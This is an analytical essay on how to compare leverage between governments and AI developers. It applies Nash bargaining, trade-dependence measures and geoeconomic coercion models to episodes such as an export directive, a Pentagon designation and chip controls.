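The most useful comparison is between the directive and the chip controls. Both used export law, so a list of instruments would group them together, but they restricted different things. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the directive crossed a threshold by restricting access to particular models already on sale, rather than chips, money or weights. It suggests that the United States could eventually give different countries different versions of the same AI system. An American developer could do that through account settings,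 whereas a chipmaker has little control over a chip that has left the country.

Keeping the effect separate also stops people from assuming that an instrument did what its users intended. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, says the directive damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. Singh and Reuel's rows leave out that kind of damage because they record only how the target's power changes. The effect column therefore needs to cover both the target and the party using the instrument.

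The description of a channel also needs a date. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine*, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in July 2025, then sought to renegotiate them in early 2026. The instrument was still a contract and the resource was still Claude, but the limits became an obstacle once the Pentagon wanted something they ruled out.

The chip controls cause more trouble because they act on two parties. Nvidia depends on Washington for permission to sell, while Chinese developers depend on Nvidia for chips. The table describes only Nvidia's side. The directive has the same problem, since foreign customers depended on the model itself. The solution is to give each pair of parties a separate entry that records who is acting on whom, as Singh and Reuel do.

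Equity is hard to classify because the resources column is for things that someone might withhold, and OpenAI was offering to give something away. Official goodwill is a guess about what the company hoped to get in return, and OpenAI may simply have believed that the public should share in its profits. For an offer like this, marking the resource as uncertain and leaving the effect blank is more honest than calling the offer leverage.

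The three columns alone won't predict who gives way. The resource column comes closest, but only if it also records how easily the party could find a substitute. The instrument mostly affects how fast the pressure works and whether a court can stop it. Having two people independently fill in the columns for a few dozen cases would test the separation, which is an improvement only if they agree more often than they would using the labels "political", "economic" and "technical".

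## How can leverage in different channels be compared?

To compare leverage across channels, an analyst has to estimate what each side would lose if the relationship broke down, and how much of that loss the other side could cause. Recording the instrument, resource and effect of a dispute doesn't show, for example, whether an export licence gives a government more leverage than a contract does.

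### Unequal dependence

Emerson equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A, but deliberately gave no exact formula for dependence. He left researchers to find out how B's desire for something combines with the ease of getting it elsewhere, and thought different settings would need different measures.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied dependence between countries, including how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. He argued that both countries can benefit from trade, but if one needs it more, the other gains power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, now a measure of competition between firms, began as a measure of the economic power of nations.

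Suppose two countries trade $10 billion of goods a year, which is 25% of the smaller country's trade and 1% of the larger one's. Stopping the trade would hurt the smaller country much more, so the larger one can ask for more in return for continuing it. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, similarly use unequal dependence on imports to study the power that countries get from trade.

The same comparison would make the Pentagon look far more dependent on Anthropic than Anthropic was on the Pentagon. But it covers only what the two sides bought from each other, so it leaves out the Pentagon's influence over Anthropic's other customers.

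### Dividing the gains from a deal

When two sides bargain, both usually gain from agreeing, so they are really arguing about how to divide the gain. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). In its simplest form, each side gets its outside option plus half of what the agreement adds. If $V$ is the value of the agreement, and $d_G$ and $d_C$ are the outside options of the government and the company, they get:

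$$x_G = d_G + \frac{V - d_G - d_C}{2} \qquad x_C = d_C + \frac{V - d_G - d_C}{2}$$

Suppose a government wants an AI system from a company, and a deal would be worth 100 to the two of them combined. Without a deal, the government could use a worse system worth 50 to it, and the company could sell its computing time to someone else for a profit of 10. The deal adds 40, which they split equally, so the government ends up with 70 and the company with 30.

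Now suppose the government threatens to bar the company from all other public work if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower the government's outside option by 5, to 45, and the company's by 40, to −30. The agreement now adds 85, because both sides would now do worse without it. The government gets 87.5 and the company 12.5, even though the government hasn't carried out the threat.

If both sides think the courts have a 50% chance of blocking the threat, they should average the two outcomes. The outside options become 47.5 and −10, and the company's share recovers to 21.25.

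If the government instead made no threat but found a better supplier, its outside option would rise to 65 and the company would get 22.5.

| | Government's outside option | Company's outside option | Government gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Threat certain to take effect | 45 | −30 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Threat with a 50% chance | 47.5 | −10 | 78.75 | 21.25 |
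| Better supplier, no threat | 65 | 10 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

Rearranging the formula shows why the cost to the side making the threat matters as much as the cost to its target:

$$x_G = \frac{V + d_G - d_C}{2}$$

The split depends only on the difference between the two sides' outside options. A threat that would leave each side 20 worse off does not change the split, however frightening it sounds.

In the example, the government also does almost as well with an alternative supplier as with a threat that might fail in court. If the talks collapse, it has 65 with the new supplier, but only 45 if it carries out the threat. The example leaves out the cost of finding the supplier.

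### When the model's assumptions fail

Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, can compare their own desires accurately, are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats. Real disputes between governments and AI companies break most of Nash's assumptions.

The two sides often disagree about how strong a threat is. Suppose the government in the example is sure that the courts will allow its threat and so expects 87.5, while the company is sure that they won't and expects 30. Together they expect 117.5 from an agreement worth 100, so they may fail to agree even though both would gain from a deal. Something like this may have happened in February, when neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could know how judges would rule on the designation.

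A threat may also not be credible. Once the talks have failed, the government in the example gets 50 from doing nothing and 45 from carrying out its threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that an opponent can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. A government might still carry out its threat to show other companies that it means what it says. That benefit should be included in the calculation, but it is hard to quantify.

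Waiting can hurt one side more than the other. Binmore and colleagues describe a model in which two sides take turns making offers and each loses value with every delay. When offers follow each other quickly, the company's share of the gain approaches:

$$\frac{r_G}{r_G + r_C}$$

Here $r_G$ and $r_C$ are the rates at which delay reduces the value of a deal to the government and the company. If a deal loses 1% of its value a week for the government and 3% for the company, the company gets only a quarter of the gain. This is partly why a developer whose newest model is offline has reason to settle quickly.

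Economists also disagree about how outside options should affect a deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticise the common practice of putting each side's best alternative directly into Nash's formula, as the example above does. They argue that an alternative should affect the deal only if one side would leave to take it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

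The difference can be large. If neither side gets anything while the talks continue, and both are equally patient, they would split the 100 equally. The government's alternative of 50 is no better than its half, so it doesn't affect the split, and the company gets 50 instead of 30. If the supplier is worth 65 to the government, the government can insist on 65, which leaves the company with 35.

Leverage depends partly on whether a measure hurts the target during the talks or only after they fail. The June directive kept Fable offline while Anthropic and the government negotiated, which made each day without an agreement more expensive for the company. A threat to stop buying from a developer next year has no such effect. An analyst who can't tell which case applies should calculate leverage both ways and report the range.

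Other failed assumptions are harder to fix with numbers. Anthropic and the Pentagon could divide money, but "any lawful use" either covered domestic surveillance or did not. An agreement also may not last. The Pentagon reopened terms with Anthropic that it had accepted in 2025. And a third party can change the bargain, as OpenAI did by signing with the Pentagon.

### Threats across several relationships

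In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a powerful country gains leverage by combining threats. For example, it might threaten to cut a foreign bank off from both dollar payments and American technology unless the bank stops lending to a rival country. The bank complies if doing so costs it no more than losing access would:

$$\text{cost of complying} \leq \text{value with access} - \text{value without access}$$

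Say a company earns 4 a year from a government contract, 6 from that government's contractors and 10 from exports that need its permission. If the government can threaten only the contract, it can make demands that cost the company up to 4 a year. If it can threaten all three, the limit is 20. A simple comparison of Anthropic's and the Pentagon's dealings leaves out this added leverage.

The theory covers foreign firms and governments over which the powerful country has no direct legal control, so it fits ASML or a French ministry better than Anthropic, which has to obey American law. The arithmetic of combined threats still applies when the government bargains with an American company, as the Pentagon did in February.

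Clayton and colleagues define a country's "micro-power" as the largest loss it can impose on a target through the actions it demands, and its "macro-power" as the value of those actions to the country. The two can differ greatly. Giving official testers earlier access to a model might be a small burden for a developer, yet be worth a great deal to a government that can't otherwise find out what the model can do. A government with modest leverage can therefore gain a lot by asking for something that burdens the target little.

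### Why the last few per cent matter

Control over a supply gives much more power as the share controlled approaches 100%. According to Clayton and colleagues, controlling 95% of an input gives disproportionately more power than controlling 85%, because at 85% the target has a meaningful alternative. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) estimates power from how much a country spends on each supplier and how easily it can substitute one for another.

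A simple formula of the same type gives an idea of the scale. If a supplier receives a share $s$ of what a buyer spends on some input, and $\sigma$ measures how easily the buyer can substitute other suppliers, losing that supplier multiplies the cost of the input by:

$$(1 - s)^{-1/(\sigma - 1)}$$

With $\sigma = 3$, losing a supplier that had 75% of the spending doubles the cost. Losing one that had 85% multiplies the cost by 2.6, and losing one that had 95% multiplies it by 4.5. The damage therefore grows much more between 85% and 95% than between 75% and 85%.

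This formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price, which is roughly true for some buyers and badly wrong for others. The Pentagon is a small customer in the AI market, so OpenAI or Google could easily meet its needs. Chinese developers need far too many chips for Huawei to supply them as easily. Huawei's share of the Chinese market therefore makes American chip controls look weaker than they are.

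Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power over other countries relies on financial services, while nearly all of China's comes from manufacturing. In many countries, the United States and its allies control more than 80% or 90% of the supply of global financial services. This helps explain why an AI developer that wanted to escape the US government's power would have as much trouble with banks as with chips.

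### Pressing a company or its government

The United States can keep ASML's machines out of China by pressuring ASML or by pressuring the Dutch government to control the exports. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) works out when each approach is better for the country applying the pressure.

Suppose the United States wants a small country to stop using Huawei's network equipment, and threatens to cut off American supplies. The country's telecoms firms use Huawei and would lose 12 by dropping it but only 5 by losing American supplies, so threatening them alone would fail. The country's chemical firms don't use Huawei, but they would lose 30 without American supplies. Threatening the government would therefore work, because the country as a whole would lose 35 by refusing and only 12 by complying.

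Pressuring firms has a different advantage. Network equipment is more useful when many firms use it, so each firm that drops Huawei makes it less attractive to the rest. A firm deciding alone ignores this effect on the others. After a few firms have dropped Huawei, the next might lose only 4 by doing the same, so a threat worth 5 would be enough. A government would consider the effect on all its firms and resist more.

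AI developers may face a similar problem, because each one that accepted the Pentagon's terms made it easier for the Pentagon to replace the next one that refused. They would have avoided this by bargaining together, though competition law might have stopped them.

In any measure of leverage, the value at stake depends on who makes the decision. A licence may be worth little to a company but a lot to its government, or the reverse.

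### A table for the five episodes

The political scientist David Baldwin argued that full compliance is too rare to be a good test of economic pressure. As *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises his argument, an analyst should compare the result with what would have happened without the pressure, and the cost of the pressure with the cost of other ways to pursue the same goal. These comparisons require information about both the target and whoever applies the pressure.

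The table below applies seven criteria to the five episodes. Akimitsu labels every figure on AI supply chains as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. A simpler scheme is enough here: K for known, E for estimated and U for unknown.

| | Export directive | Pentagon designation | Usage limits | Equity offer | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on whom | Commerce Department on Anthropic | Pentagon on Anthropic | Anthropic on Pentagon | OpenAI on US government | US government on Nvidia |
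| Value at stake for the target | Foreign sales of its two newest models (U) | At most $100 million a year directly (K); billions from other customers (E) | Claude on classified systems (U in money) | Shares worth about $42.6 billion (E) | $2.4 billion in one quarter (K) |
| Target's substitutes | Older models outside the order (K) | Private customers (K) | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (K) | Taxes on AI companies (K) | Other sales, about 98% of revenue (K) |
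| Speed | Under five hours (K) | Customers reacted within four weeks (K) | In force from the start of the contract (K) | No announced deal after five months (K) | Immediate for new shipments (K) |
| Cost to the user | Less foreign trust in American models (U) | About seven months of moving work to other models (K) | Lost military work (K) and other customers (E) | 5% of the company, if the deal happens (E) | Customers lost to Huawei (U) |
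| Legal limits | No ruling on whether access is an export (U) | Wider ban blocked, narrower one upheld (K) | Anthropic could sue over a breach but not detect one (K) | Probably needs an act of Congress (E) | Clear authority over physical exports (K) |
| Reversibility | Lifted after 18 days (K) | Courts can lift it, but the Pentagon has changed suppliers (K) | Anthropic could drop the limits, but the Pentagon needs it less now (K) | Shares would be hard to get back (E) | Licences can return, but Huawei keeps what it has learned (E) |
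| Harm to third parties | Users everywhere lost both models (K) | Over 100 customers worried or confused (K) | Effect on military users (U) | Rivals might lose official favour (U) | Chinese buyers get fewer good chips (E) |

Scoring each row from one to five and adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a high score for speed would hide the fact that a very fast threat against something worthless gives no leverage. The value at stake and the lack of substitutes have to come first. The other rows then show how much of the potential loss a threat can cause, and how much it would harm whoever makes it.

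For example, if Anthropic thought the Pentagon's wider measures would cost it $2 billion, even a 5% chance that they would take full effect mattered as much as a year of the contract:

$$5\% \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million}$$

So a designation that would probably fail in court could still be a stronger threat than cancelling the contract. This assumes that Anthropic cares only about the average loss. A company that feared for its survival would give more weight to the worst outcome.

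A comparison should consider speed and legal limits together. The export directive had its effect before any court ruled on it, whereas a judge soon blocked the Pentagon's wider measures. A government with a weak legal case can gain a lot from a measure that works quickly, but very little from one that takes a year to cause harm.

The number of substitutes depends on who might cut off the supply. Usage of frontier models is spread across many firms. But when Akimitsu groups developers by country, the concentration index for 2026 so far is about 5,539, which is higher than it would be if two countries each had half the usage.

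The most important figure missing from the table is the value of the foreign sales that Anthropic risked in June. Without it, nobody can say how much the directive succeeded because of money and how much because it was a legal order.

### Common mistakes

**Comparing a company with a country's GDP.** Singh and Reuel observe that firms such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries. But a valuation is the price investors put on all the future profits they expect, while GDP is what a country produces in a single year. Revenue is an annual figure like GDP, but it includes the value of what the company bought from others, which GDP leaves out. If a developer has $50 billion in revenue and spends $35 billion of it on rented computing and other supplies, it adds only $15 billion to GDP.

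Even a correct comparison of size would reveal little about leverage. The share of a country's economy that relies on a company is a better measure. Singh and Reuel report that technology made up 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024. This suggests that the country has a lot to lose, but the figure covers a whole industry, and no single developer can threaten to withdraw all of it.

Treating a threat as a result can overstate leverage. Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February and still didn't get Claude without its two limits. Even when a target gives something up, it might have given up part of it without the threat. Anthropic's promises to government testers after the June directive partly continued older cooperation, so only what they added to that cooperation counts as a gain from the directive.

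A threat can have an effect even if nobody carries it out. Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats never materialise if their targets comply. A study that counted only open disputes would leave out OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6, and so understate the government's leverage.

They suggest using language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure that never became public policy. In their research, Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. The same method could work for AI developers now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. But it would miss pressure that executives don't disclose, and a company negotiating with the White House has good reasons to say little.

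**Inferring cause from timing.** The Commerce Department lifted the export directive a week after Legion Legaltech sued over it. The lawsuit, the new filter or Anthropic's promises might have persuaded officials, and the dates fit all three explanations. Internal messages showing what officials were waiting for would be much better evidence, as would a similar case in which a company fixed the problem and nobody sued.

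A table comparing channels records leverage at one moment, but using leverage often prompts countermoves that change it. After the West imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this partly explains why the much harsher financial sanctions after 2022 had a rather muted effect. Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on research and development.

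In the bargaining example, suppose the company uses its strong position to get 35 this year instead of 30. This annoys the government, which then finds the supplier worth 65. The company gets only 22.5 in each later year, so it has gained 5 once and loses 7.5 every year after that. A company may still do this if it needs the money now or expects the government to look for other suppliers anyway.

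For the same reason, a powerful country can gain by limiting its own threats. In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, other countries expect the dominant country to exploit them, so each builds its own alternative and cuts itself off completely. Everyone ends up poorer, and the dominant country has nobody left to threaten. If it can commit to limiting its threats, the others stay in its network and it keeps more of its power.

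That result depends on the others believing the commitment. The model also assumes that every country can build an alternative, which is realistic for payment systems but much less so for frontier AI. American leverage over countries that can't train their own frontier models may therefore shrink more slowly than the theory predicts.
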